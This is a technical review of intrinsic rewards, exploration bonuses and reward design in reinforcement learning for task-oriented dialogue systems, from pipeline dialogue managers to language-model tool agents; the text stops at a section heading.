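# Intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue: exploration bonuses and reward design

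## How a task-oriented dialogue system learns by reinforcement

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that talks with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a table, finding a train or choosing a laptop. Developers first wrote the behaviour of these systems by hand, as decision trees meant to cover every possible conversation. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

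The reward is hard to learn from because a conversation may run for ten turns or more, and the system usually finds out only at the end whether the user got what they wanted. Researchers call such a reward sparse. One proposed remedy is to add intrinsic rewards, which the system computes for itself during the conversation, for instance when it reaches an unfamiliar situation or learns something about what the user wants. Whether they help depends a good deal on the rest of the system.

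### One dialogue through the pipeline

The classical design for a task-oriented dialogue system is a chain of modules, called a pipeline. *What does the user want?* (2021), a paper on rewarding a system for gathering information, contains a restaurant dialogue short enough to follow in full.

The user opens by saying they need a restaurant. In a spoken system, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language-understanding module then turns the text into a dialogue act, which is the structured meaning of an utterance. Here the act is inform(type=restaurant). Because recognition is unreliable, the module passes on several candidate acts, each with a confidence score.

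A belief tracker uses these candidates to update the belief state, the system's record of the conversation, which includes a probability for each value the user may want. The record consists of slots, the properties the system must fill or report, such as price range, area or type of food. The possible values for price range are cheap, moderate, expensive, "don't care" and "none", where "none" means the user has not yet expressed a wish. After the opening request, "none" has a probability of 1.

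Now the dialogue policy chooses what to do. This is the module that reinforcement learning trains. It reads the belief state and selects a system act, request(pricerange), which a language-generation module turns into a question. The user asks for something cheap, but the tracker leaves half the probability on other values, so the policy selects confirm(pricerange). The user says yes and asks for the address. The belief about the price range has moved like this:

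| Point in the dialogue | Cheap | Moderate | Expensive | Don't care | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the answer to the price question | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After the user's confirmation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Then the policy blunders. It says goodbye without giving the address, and the dialogue fails, although both of its questions were sensible.

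Trackers differ in how they compute these numbers. Wesselmann (2018), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, a Cambridge master's thesis, used a simple one called the focus tracker. If o(s) is the weight that the latest observation gives to value s, the new belief is

bₜ(s) = (1 − Σ o(s′)) · bₜ₋₁(s) + o(s).

The tracker multiplies the old belief by one minus the total weight of the new evidence, then adds the new evidence. A faintly heard word has little weight, so it changes the belief only slightly. If the belief is as in the second row of the table and a new observation puts 0.8 on "cheap", the probability of "cheap" becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9, while "moderate" drops to 0.06 and "expensive" to 0.04.

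Two hand-written components surround the policy. The first is a short list of summary actions, which the policy chooses from because there would be far too many options if every restaurant name and value were spelled out. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) uses five general actions plus three per slot (request, confirm, select), which makes 14 for a domain with three slots. Simple rules then fill in the details. In a sample dialogue that Wesselmann presents, the summary action for offering an alternative becomes inform(name="tiffin truck", food="indian").

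An action mask is a set of rules that forbids actions that make no sense in the current state, such as confirming a type of food nobody has mentioned. Menus and masks both speed up learning. They also reduce the need for an exploration bonus, because the designer has already ruled out many options the learner would otherwise have to try.

### The decision process and its learners

Reinforcement learning treats the conversation as a Markov decision process. The state b is the belief state and the action a is the system act. The transition probability p(b′ | b, a) is the probability that belief state b′ comes next, and it accounts for both the user's reply and the recogniser's errors. After each action the learner receives a reward r. The user's goal is hidden, so the problem is strictly only partially observable, and using the belief as the state is the standard way to handle this.

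The learner tries to maximise the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Casanueva and colleagues set γ to 0.99, at which a payment ten turns away still counts for about 90 per cent of its face value. A policy π(a | b) gives the probability of each action in each belief state. Its value function Q is the return to expect from taking action a in state b and following the policy from then on:

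Qᵖ(b, a) = E[Rₜ | bₜ = b, aₜ = a], with the superscript p standing for the policy π.

A system that knows Q for the best policy can follow that policy by taking the action with the highest value. Most learners also use the fact that Q satisfies a recursion. Under the best policy, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. A learner that updates one step at a time therefore passes the reward for success back, turn by turn, to the early questions that made success possible. This takes many dialogues when the reward is sparse.

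Three learning algorithms recur in work on intrinsic rewards for dialogue. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN), is a neural network that estimates Q. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's current estimate and the one-step target just described. It uses turns drawn at random from a store of past dialogues and computes the targets with an older, temporarily frozen copy of the network. Without these two techniques, the estimates tend to be unstable.

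ACER (actor-critic with experience replay) has an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates Q to evaluate the actor's choices. It reuses stored dialogues, reweighting them because an earlier policy produced them, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits policy updates more simply. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for large changes.

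All of these algorithms must sometimes try actions with low estimated values, or they could never correct estimates that are too low. DQN and ACER usually use ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. For DQN, Casanueva and colleagues started ε at 0.3 and lowered it to 0.05 over 4,000 dialogues. Random actions are a crude way to explore a conversation because many of them just repeat a question or change the subject.

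### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, comes from outside the learner and concerns the task. Typically, the system receives a positive reward for meeting the user's request, minus a small penalty for every turn. The learning system computes an intrinsic reward from its own models or beliefs, without reference to the outcome.

In the failed restaurant dialogue, the price question and the confirmation each received only the turn penalty under the task reward, because the system never earned the reward for success. The intrinsic reward in *What does the user want?* measures, from 0 to 1, how far a question shifts the belief about its slot. The price question scored 1.0 because it moved all the probability off "none", while the confirmation scored 0.22 because it only sharpened an existing belief.

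"Intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from, and rewards with quite different purposes share the label. An exploration bonus rewards unfamiliar states or actions; Wesselmann's version rewards the policy when its next belief state is hard to predict. Such a bonus should fade as the learner becomes familiar with its environment. The information gain reward in *What does the user want?* does not fade in this way, because even an experienced system does not know at first what a new user wants.

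### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Papers on dialogue use "end-to-end" to describe either a pipeline that researchers train or test as a whole, or a single model that takes in the text of the conversation and outputs the text of the reply. The difference matters when comparing results.

*End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*, a survey by Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023), distinguishes "modularly" from "fully" end-to-end systems. A modularly end-to-end system still produces a belief state, queries a database and selects an act before it replies, but training adjusts all these steps together. A fully end-to-end system learns from conversations and the database alone, without annotations for the steps in between. Confusingly, "end-to-end evaluation" in the *ConvLab-2* toolkit (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) means letting any assembled system, including a pipeline, hold complete conversations and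 scoring the result.

Studies of intrinsic rewards have mostly used a pipeline of modules in which only the policy learns, and have tested the pipeline as a whole. For example, the system in *Enhancing End-to-End Multi-Task Dialogue Systems* (Kamuni, Shah and colleagues, 2024) has separate modules despite the paper's title, with a rule-based tracker and template sentences. It leaves out language understanding so that errors there cannot affect the comparison. In the experiments by Wesselmann and in *What does the user want?*, the policy and simulated user also exchange dialogue acts instead of sentences, though *What does the user want?* added a text interface for a trial with people.

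The pipeline was a defensible choice for its time. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 systems of different designs on the same 1,000 user goals. The best pipeline succeeded in 80.9 per cent of dialogues, and the better of two text-to-text models in 48.5 per cent. However, that pipeline had a hand-written policy, and replacing it with one trained by reinforcement learning cut success to 54.1 per cent.

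The same experiment shows why it is better to test a system on whole conversations. One belief tracker was slightly more accurate than another when tested alone (48.6 against 46.7 per cent of turns entirely right), but the system that used it completed fewer dialogues (22.4 against 27.8 per cent).

### Simulated users, test beds and metrics

A policy that learns from scratch needs thousands of conversations, and it handles the early ones badly. Recorded dialogues cannot fully replace live ones, because what a user says next depends on what the system has just done. Researchers therefore train the policy against a user simulator, a program that imitates a user.

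The common type of user simulator is agenda-based. At the start of each dialogue, it draws a goal with constraints (Japanese food, in the centre) and requests (the address, the phone number). It keeps the dialogue acts for pursuing that goal on a stack and works through them as the conversation proceeds. The simulator of Casanueva and colleagues has 26 behavioural parameters, such as how often the user repeats things, and redraws them for every dialogue. A separate error model corrupts some of the user's acts to imitate recognition errors. The semantic error rate is the share of acts it corrupts. Simulated users are cheaper and far more consistent than people, but their consistency is also a weakness.

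That simulator belongs to PyDial, an open-source toolkit on which Casanueva and colleagues built the benchmark used in much of the work on intrinsic rewards. The benchmark's three domains are restaurants in Cambridge (3 slots that a user can constrain), restaurants in San Francisco (6) and laptops (11). Each domain has six environments, making 18 tasks. The last three columns below give success rates in per cent, for DQN after 4,000 training dialogues and for a hand-written policy.

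| Environment | Semantic error rate | Action masks | Simulated user | DQN, Cambridge | DQN, laptops | Hand-written, laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | on | standard | 93.9 | 70.1 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 0% | off | standard | 91.9 | 74.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 15% | on | standard | 93.4 | 61.1 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 15% | off | standard | 90.0 | 68.7 | 89.6 |
| 5 | 15% | on | unfriendly | 90.7 | 45.5 | 85.1 |
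| 6 | 30% | on | standard | 87.8 | 46.1 | 76.1 |

The "unfriendly" user volunteers hardly any information. Removing the masks did DQN little harm, but a natural actor-critic in the same benchmark fell from 91.4 to 55.1 per cent on laptops. Averaged over all 18 tasks, the hand-written policy reached 92.1 per cent and the best learned one 80.7. Learning could therefore improve considerably in the larger domains but very little in Cambridge, where a bonus can add only a few points to a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten.

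The other main test bed is MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 written dialogues between two people, one of whom played the system. Its conversations are harder because most span several domains, such as a hotel and then a train. For reinforcement learning, MultiWOZ mainly supplies the domains, the database and examples to imitate, while ConvLab-2 supplies the simulated user and ready-made policies, including PPO. On MultiWOZ, Kamuni and colleagues used a belief state of 340 numbers and a policy with 209 possible outputs, compared with 14 summary actions in Cambridge restaurants.

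Three rates measure the outcome, and Kamuni and colleagues report all of them:

- The completion rate is the share of dialogues in which the system supplied everything the user asked for, whether or not it was correct.
- The success rate is the share in which everything the user asked for was correctly provided. Takanobu and colleagues count a success only if the system answers every request and the place it offers meets every constraint.
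- The booking rate is the share of dialogues calling for a booking in which the system made the right one.

A system that gives the phone number of an expensive restaurant to a user who wanted a cheap one has completed the dialogue without meeting the user's goal. PyDial's success rates cover a single domain, so they are not comparable with those from MultiWOZ.

### How such systems are built now

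As of 2026, the usual starting point is a large language model that calls tools, which are functions that look up or change database records. Some of the older structure remains. For example, in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write out the dialogue state as slots and values, then the dialogue act, then the reply. The model first learns to imitate human dialogues, then learns by PPO from conversations with a simulated user.

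More often, there are no intermediate steps, and the model chooses freely between calling a tool and sending a message. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind, covering retail, airline and telecom support. It still defines the problem as a decision process. The state consists of the databases and the conversation history, an action is a tool call or a message, and the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. In the telecom domain, the program checks, for example, whether the customer's mobile data now works. A second language model plays the customer and can operate a mock phone, so the agent has to talk the simulated customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode.

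Language models have largely taken over the simulator's role in this work. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes them as successors to the simulators long used in task-oriented dialogue. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), on reinforcement learning for multi-step tool use, uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the user in its τ²-bench tests. The realism of such users remains an issue. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent succeeded with 63.6 per cent of real users and with 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of those played by leading commercial models.

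The task has changed little and is still hard. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,620 problems, gives the simulated user a hidden goal made up of slots and values, which the agent must discover by asking questions. For example, one user wants to know when "a big game" takes place, meaning a Lakers game in October. Each dialogue contains three requests. The best of nine language models resolved 69.6 per cent of the requests but only 39.8 per cent of the full dialogues.

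Sparse rewards are still used. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters in conversations of up to 30 turns per task, with GPT-4o as the user. The reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. They chose not to reward intermediate steps, arguing that such rewards can discourage a model from exploring and encourage it to exploit the format of a tool call.

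## Writing the task reward and deciding whether a bonus is needed

A reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, as in MUA-RL, doesn't account for the length of the conversation. Researchers usually correct this by subtracting a penalty for every turn, and some also penalize failure. The sizes of the reward and penalties determine how strongly training favors shorter conversations over completing more tasks.

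### The usual reward schemes

In the PyDial benchmark, Casanueva and colleagues give a reward of 20 for success and subtract 1 for each turn, with a limit of 25 turns. A success in 7 turns therefore returns 20 − 7 = 13, and a failure that runs to the limit returns −25. With their discount factor of 0.99, and the 20 arriving on the last turn, the discounted returns from the start of these dialogues are 12.0 and −22.2.

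*BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of exploration in movie booking, used a reward of 40 for success and −10 for failure, again with −1 per turn. Another common scheme bases the rewards on the turn limit, L: 2L for success, −L for failure, and −1 per turn. *Dialogue Environments Are Different from Games* (Wang and Chen, 2019) used this scheme with a limit of 40 turns for movie tickets and 30 for restaurants and taxis.

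The table applies each scheme to the same dialogues, without discounting.

| Success / failure / each turn | Success in 7 turns | Failure in 25 turns | Failure in 1 turn | Success rate that one turn is worth | Chance of success needed to beat hanging up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 / 0 / −1 | 13 | −25 | −1 | 5 points | 63% |
| +40 / −10 / −1 | 33 | −35 | −11 | 2 points | 35% |
| +60 / −30 / −1 (limit of 30) | 53 | −55 | −31 | 1.1 points | 22% |

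Under the PyDial scheme, success and failure differ by 20 in reward, so saving one turn is worth as much as 5 percentage points of success. A policy can therefore earn more reward while failing more often. In the benchmark's Cambridge restaurants domain with 15 per cent semantic errors, DQN earned an average reward of 11.9 and the hand-written policy earned 11.0, even though DQN failed twice as often, with a success rate of 93.4 per cent against 96.7 per cent. DQN's dialogues were shorter, at about 6.8 turns compared with 8.3, as calculated from the reward formula.

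The last column gives the chance of success above which a policy expects more reward from continuing a dialogue than from ending it immediately, assuming that successful dialogues take 7 turns and failed ones take 25. Under the PyDial scheme, this threshold is 63 per cent. Early in training, a policy may be well below it and get more reward by hanging up, which can teach it to end dialogues before completing the task. A larger gap between the rewards for success and failure lowers the threshold.

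The final reward can also be more detailed. *KB-InfoBot*, the system in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), returns a ranked list of five results. It receives 2 if the item the user wanted comes first, 1.6 if it comes second, and so on down to 0.4. A failure gives a reward of -1, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The reward for ranking distinguishes a near miss from a perfect answer, but it still arrives only at the end of the conversation.

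### Why a good question in a failed dialogue gets no credit

Under the PyDial scheme, the failed restaurant dialogue returns −3. If the policy had given the address before saying goodbye, the return would have been 20 − 4 = 16. The price question is the same in both conversations, but its return is −3 in one and 16 in the other because the reward doesn't distinguish a sound question from a mistake two turns later.

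Geishauser (2023), in *Dense Rewards and Continual Reinforcement Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue Policies*, calls this the credit assignment problem and compares it to finding the moves that won or lost a game of chess. A learner must average over many conversations to solve it, and how many it needs depends heavily on how often it succeeds.

Suppose a good question doubles the chance of success. Ignoring turn penalties, an increase from 40 to 80 per cent raises the expected reward under the PyDial scheme by 8, and about ten dialogues with the question and ten without are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. An increase from 1 to 2 per cent raises the expected reward by only 0.2, and the same comparison takes about 1,200 dialogues of each kind. If the policy never succeeds with or without the question, the comparison cannot show that the question was good, however many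 dialogues are collected.

Sparse rewards therefore cause two problems, which need different remedies. A learner that never reaches a success has an exploration problem, which an exploration bonus is meant to solve. A learner that sometimes succeeds but cannot identify which turns mattered has a credit assignment problem. It needs better feedback on individual turns, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states may not help.

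### A task on which random exploration never succeeded

The movie-booking task of Lipton and colleagues is an extreme case of the exploration problem. The policy chose among 39 actions, and the simulator added recognition errors. A DQN that explored at random did not succeed once in thousands of dialogues. If a booking required only five particular actions in a row, choosing at random would produce them about once in 90 million attempts. Real dialogues are less strict, so this figure overstates the difficulty.

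As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based agent that succeeded in 18.3 per cent of dialogues, let it hold 100 conversations, and added these to the store of past experience from which DQN learns. They call this replay buffer spiking. It works because DQN can learn from turns that another agent produced, and about 18 of the 100 dialogues would have ended with the large reward.

Even one successful dialogue in the replay buffer could get learning started. Storing 1,000 dialogues instead of 100 made learning faster at first but the final policy worse, so more examples from a weak teacher are not always better. Without any stored examples, no method in the study achieved a single success, even with an exploration bonus. A great many unfamiliar conversations end without a ticket being booked, and novelty alone does not guide the agent towards the few that end with one.

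### Thompson sampling from a Bayesian network

The examples allowed Lipton and colleagues to compare ways of exploring. Their own method, the BBQ-network (BBQN), represents each weight of a neural network as a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single number. Training fits these distributions to the observed dialogues, while a penalty keeps them close to a broad starting distribution. Where the data do not determine an action's value, the weights remain uncertain, and so does the estimated value.

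The policy explores by Thompson sampling. At each turn it draws one complete set of weights from the distributions, uses them to compute the value of every action, and takes the action with the highest value. In effect, it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given what it has learned so far.

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 8 with a standard deviation of 3. If the two estimates vary independently, Thompson sampling chooses the second action about 26 per cent of the time. It would almost never choose a third action with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ε-greedy exploration would try the second and third actions equally often, because its random choices don't depend on the estimates. Lipton and colleagues tried adding random actions to Thompson sampling and saw no benefit.

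They tested the learners with and without VIME, an information bonus that rewards transitions that change the learner's model of how its environment behaves. The task had two versions. In the fixed domain, all slots were available from the beginning. In the growing domain, training began with eight essential items and added a new slot every ten rounds of 50 dialogues each. The table gives percentage success rates over 10,000 simulated dialogues, averaged over five runs. The ranges cover two ways of computing the training targets.

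| Learner | Fixed domain | Growing domain |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, ε-greedy | 26.9 | 35.0 |
| DQN, actions drawn in proportion to their estimated promise (Boltzmann) | 26.6 | 24.4 |
| DQN, ten value estimates trained on different samples (bootstrap) | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DQN with the information bonus | 37.0–38.9 | 36.8–37.5 |
| BBQN | 48.8–50.3 | 67.2–68.5 |
| BBQN with the information bonus | 48.6–49.4 | 68.1–71.2 |

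In the fixed domain, the bonus improved DQN by 10 to 12 points. Changing the exploration method improved it by more than 20, and adding the bonus on top made no significant difference, so the bonus looks like a partial substitute for good exploration here. In the growing domain, where unfamiliar slots keep arriving and a bonus should help more, it raised one version of BBQN by 4 points and lowered the other by 0.4, so the evidence is thin even there.

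Lipton et al. also ran 398 conversations with colleagues from their own institutions. BBQN performed significantly better than DQN in the fixed domain. In the growing domain, the two performed equally well before the new slots were added, and BBQN performed significantly better afterwards. The trial did not include the learners with the bonus.

### When exploring made a policy worse

Wang and Chen compared four options for DQN: ε-greedy exploration, noisy networks, a curiosity reward for dialogue states that are hard to predict, and no exploration strategy. A noisy network adds random noise to its weights and learns how large the noise should be. They ran each option with five random seeds in the movie, restaurant and taxi domains.

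The ranking changed with the domain. Noisy networks did best for movies and taxis but very badly for restaurants. Curiosity improved on plain DQN in most settings, but only slightly for restaurants. Wang and Chen attribute curiosity's success to the learning signal it keeps supplying when the policy is stuck in a pattern that never earns the task reward.

ε-greedy exploration failed in all three domains. That result owes something to the settings, though. Wang and Chen started ε at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.95 after every dialogue, so it had fallen to about 1.5 per cent after only 50 dialogues. Casanueva and colleagues spread the reduction over 4,000 dialogues. The comparison shows that a very short burst of random actions is not enough, which is a weaker finding than that ε-greedy exploration does not suit dialogue.

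Wang and Chen then switched to a dueling DQN. This network estimates separately how good a state is and how much better or worse each action is than the average action in that state:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, ·).

Without any exploration strategy, one DQN variant outperformed the other four tested. In the restaurant domain, every exploration strategy added to it, including curiosity, made it worse. In the movie-ticket domain, noisy networks made it worse, while curiosity and ε-greedy exploration made almost no difference.

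They hypothesize, plausibly, that restaurant dialogues tolerate fewer wrong actions, so exploration hurts the policy more than it helps it learn. They also report that some of the five runs of ordinary DQN ended near zero success, and one such run can shift a five-run average considerably. Still, anyone planning to add a bonus should take the restaurant result seriously, because a better value network removed the need for exploration and the bonus that had helped the weaker learner then hurt performance.

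### Demonstrations

Replay buffer spiking only gives the learner examples of success. A stronger approach first trains it to imitate an expert. *Show Us the Way* (Gordon-Hall, Gorinski and colleagues, 2020) tried this on MultiWOZ, with 300 possible actions and a state of 392 binary features. After 2.5 million turns of training, a DQN completed 15 per cent of its dialogues.

Their alternative, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, adds a term to the usual loss:

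maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The term falls to zero only when the learner values the expert's action at least 0.8 above every other action. Without this margin, the learner could overrate actions the expert avoided, because the demonstrations contain no data on them. The learner keeps the expert's turns in its store permanently and adds its own experience as it learns.

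With a rule-based expert that never failed, the trained policy reached 98 per cent success, but a developer who has such an expert could simply use it. The more useful result came from an expert trained on recorded conversations. That expert succeeded only 61 per cent of the time, and the policy that learned from it reached 85 per cent.

These tests used dialogue acts. When Gordon-Hall and colleagues added language understanding and generation, the two trained policies fell to 53 and 49 per cent, and the previously perfect rule-based policy fell to 50. The policy was no longer the main obstacle, and an exploration bonus would not have fixed the language modules.

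### Masks and a different learner

Action masks need no training data and help most early in training. Casanueva and colleagues tested them with DQN in the Cambridge restaurants domain, without recognition errors. After 1,000 dialogues, the success rate was 88.6 per cent with masks and 67.6 per cent without. After 4,000 dialogues, the gap had shrunk to 2 percentage points.

Action masks do not always help. In the San Francisco restaurants domain, DQN scored 84.3 per cent without masks and 65.0 per cent with them after 4,000 dialogues. Casanueva and colleagues warn that badly designed masks can lead to poor policies, but they also found DQN very unstable in the larger domains, so it is hard to say whether the masks or the instability explains the result.

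Changing the learner can achieve more than either. Under the same conditions, with masks on, GP-SARSA reached 96.1 per cent and DQN reached 65.0. GP-SARSA models the value function as a Gaussian process, which tracks the uncertainty of each estimate, so it needs no separate exploration rule. However, its computing requirements grow quickly with the amount of data. When Lipton and colleagues tried a Gaussian process on movie booking, memory use had grown enormously by the tenth round.

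### Escaping dead ends

Some exploration is wasted because the conversation can no longer succeed. *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a dead end as a state from which every continuation fails. Its method detects a dead end when the number of database entries matching the user's request drops to zero, then returns the conversation to the previous state and tries something else.

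The learner has two ways of choosing what to try. It can ask for the slot that would narrow down the database most, measured by the expected drop in entropy. With eight equally likely restaurants, a question that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, and one that splits them seven and one yields about 0.54 bits. The learner can instead block the action that caused the problem and let the policy choose again. In both cases, it also stores the original mistake with an extra penalty.

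The table shows success rates in per cent at the end of training, first without noise and then with a 10 per cent slot error rate.

| Domain | DQN | Rescue by the most informative question | Rescue by choosing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 57.5 / 50.9 | 80.2 / 62.2 | 75.9 / 69.7 |
| Restaurants | 41.1 / 42.3 | 75.8 / 43.5 | 77.2 / 58.8 |
| Taxis | 63.0 / 46.8 | 78.2 / 28.1 | 66.5 / 60.2 |

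Dead ends occurred in 64 to 88 per cent of DQN's failed dialogues, depending on the domain, so they were worth addressing. On MultiWOZ, a hard task, rescue raised success from 7 to at most 20 per cent, so most dialogues still failed.

Noise removed much of the benefit of the informative question, which did worse than plain DQN in the taxi domain. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates of information gain. Choosing again was less affected because it relies less on the system's interpretation of what the user said.

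The detection rule also catches cases that don't fit the definition. An empty set of matches may result from a misheard word, and the system could recover by checking what the user said. Going back a turn is easy in a simulator, but a real user has already heard the previous reply. The method is best understood as a way to make better use of training conversations, and it depends on a database whose matches the system can count.

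### Rewards learned from data

Another response to sparse rewards is to learn a reward for each turn. Su and colleagues trained a recurrent network in 2015 to predict intermediate rewards, according to Gordon-Hall and colleagues. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour, in this case human dialogues.

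Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, criticise the inverse approach because it often has to alternate between learning the reward and training the policy, which takes a lot of computation with large models. It also looks for a reward that justifies the recorded dialogues as expert behaviour, which makes it harder for the policy to surpass them.

They learn from rankings instead. An automatic score puts several versions of a dialogue in order, and the reward model assigns a number to every turn so that the totals reproduce the order. For two dialogues with totals J₁ and J₂, the model gives the probability that the first is better as

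P(1 better than 2) = exp(J₁) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)).

Training raises this probability whenever the first dialogue scored higher. Feng and colleagues extend the idea to lists of three or five dialogues, which provide more information per update. The model learns which kinds of turn tend to appear in better conversations without needing labels for individual turns.

They then set the discount factor to zero, so the policy is trained to maximise only the learned reward for its current turn, and the reward model handles all the credit assignment. On MultiWOZ, success rose from 74.9 per cent for the underlying text-to-text system to between 83.4 and 84.3 per cent. With a tenth of the training data, it rose from 66.9 to as much as 79.0 per cent, which suggests that learned rewards are particularly useful when examples are scarce.

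One caution is that the main score in the evaluation was also used to rank the dialogues for training. It combines two task measures, including success, with a measure of fluency. Ten people who rated responses from 50 turns did prefer Feng and colleagues' system on appropriateness and fluency. The system did not hold whole conversations with users in either test.

Turn-level rewards do not always beat a plain success signal. *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) trained a GPT-2 dialogue system and a GPT-2 simulated user on MultiWOZ and compared several rewards. One gave every turn 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. Another, designed by hand, added 0.1 for each request, subtracted 0.5 for repetition and added the share of the task completed.

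| Reward | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.0 |
| Plain success | 92.9 |
| Hand-made turn reward | 91.6 |
| Hand-made turn reward, squeezed into the range 0 to 1 | 86.4 |

With 1,000 test goals, the 1.3-point difference between the plain success reward and the hand-made reward could easily be due to chance. The hand-made reward brought no visible benefit, and rescaling it hurt performance, perhaps because every turn then received a positive reward, even a repeated one. The starting system already succeeded 83 per cent of the time, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

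Even the 10-point gain from reinforcement learning needs qualification, because the researchers had also trained the simulated user. When the final system talked to the original simulated user, it succeeded in 84.1 per cent of dialogues, barely more than before training.

### Turn-level credit in language-model agents

A pretrained language model can now often complete some tasks before any reinforcement learning. However, credit assignment has become harder because an agent may make dozens of tool calls and write thousands of words before it receives a reward.

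GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's total reward with the group average, so every turn in an attempt gets the same credit. *MICA* (2026), which studies emotional-support dialogue, objects that this reduces a whole conversation to one number. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about long searches. A failed attempt may contain many useful steps, but training on the outcome alone penalizes them as much as the final mistake.

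The methods proposed in 2025 and 2026 get their turn-level signal from different places:

- **A judge.** TARL has a language model assess each turn during training. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), it improved the pass rate on τ-bench, an earlier relative of τ²-Bench, by more than 6 per cent over strong baselines. The training also mixed in mathematics problems, so the judge may not deserve all the credit.
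- **Checks on the turn itself.** MT-GRPO scores things like the quality of a search and blends this with the final outcome. As *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes it, early turns receive credit from both sources and later turns mainly from the outcome. *MICA* similarly combines immediate rewards with long-run returns.
- **Learned values.** *VETTA* (2026) trains a small critic with two outputs, one estimating the value of whole turns and the other the value of individual tokens, the word fragments a model generates.
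- **The outcome, redistributed.** ITPO derives turn rewards from the final result without a separate reward model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that in tutoring and recommendation it was competitive with trained turn-level critics at a fraction of the computing cost. *TRACE* also avoids an additional critic and labels for individual steps. Tao and colleagues report earlier improvement and faster convergence in training.

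These methods address credit assignment. None of them rewards the model for reaching unfamiliar conversations, and they help little if every attempt fails. Under GRPO, a group in which all attempts earn 0 provides no learning signal, because no attempt differs from the average. With eight attempts per task, 92 per cent of groups fail entirely when each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, but only 17 per cent do when the chance is 20 per cent. A developer whose model succeeds about 1 per cent of the time needs easier tasks or demonstrations before refining the reward.

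### A test before adding a bonus

The first measurement is the starting policy's success rate with its normal exploration switched on. Running a thousand simulated dialogues is usually practical. If none succeeds, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and the policy first needs some successful examples. A hundred conversations from a poor rule-based agent were enough in movie booking, where the exploration bonus alone was not. If the policy already succeeds in, say, a third of its dialogues, it is finding the reward, and the problem is more likely to be in credit assignment or another module.

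The next step is to train without a bonus but with the simpler remedies in place: stored examples, sensible masks, a slower ε schedule, and a more stable learner such as a dueling DQN. Comparing the result with a hand-written policy on the same task shows how much room for improvement is left. If there is a lot, as on laptops, the failed dialogues are worth reading to see whether the policy never tries the actions it needs or tries them and misjudges their value. Only the first problem is a good reason to add an exploration bonus.

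The bonus then has to improve on that run, with the same number of training dialogues and several random seeds. In the fixed movie domain, the information bonus changed the success rate by less than 2 points in either direction compared with BBQN. Comparing it only with ε-greedy DQN would have made it look like a success, with a gain of at least 10 points.

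## Rewarding dialogue states the system cannot predict

In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" usually means a reward for prediction error. The system predicts what will follow its next action, and its bonus grows with the difference between the prediction and what actually follows. A large error suggests that the system has little experience of the situation, and the error should shrink as the system gains experience.

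Dialogue researchers borrowed the idea from research on video games. Most of them adapted the intrinsic curiosity module, introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). The module did well where task rewards were very rare. In a three-dimensional maze whose only reward lay about 350 steps from the start, a learner with the module solved the maze in two runs out of three, while one that explored at random never found the reward. A booking dialogue is much shorter, but its next state is difficult to predict because it depends on what another person says.

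### From belief state to bonus

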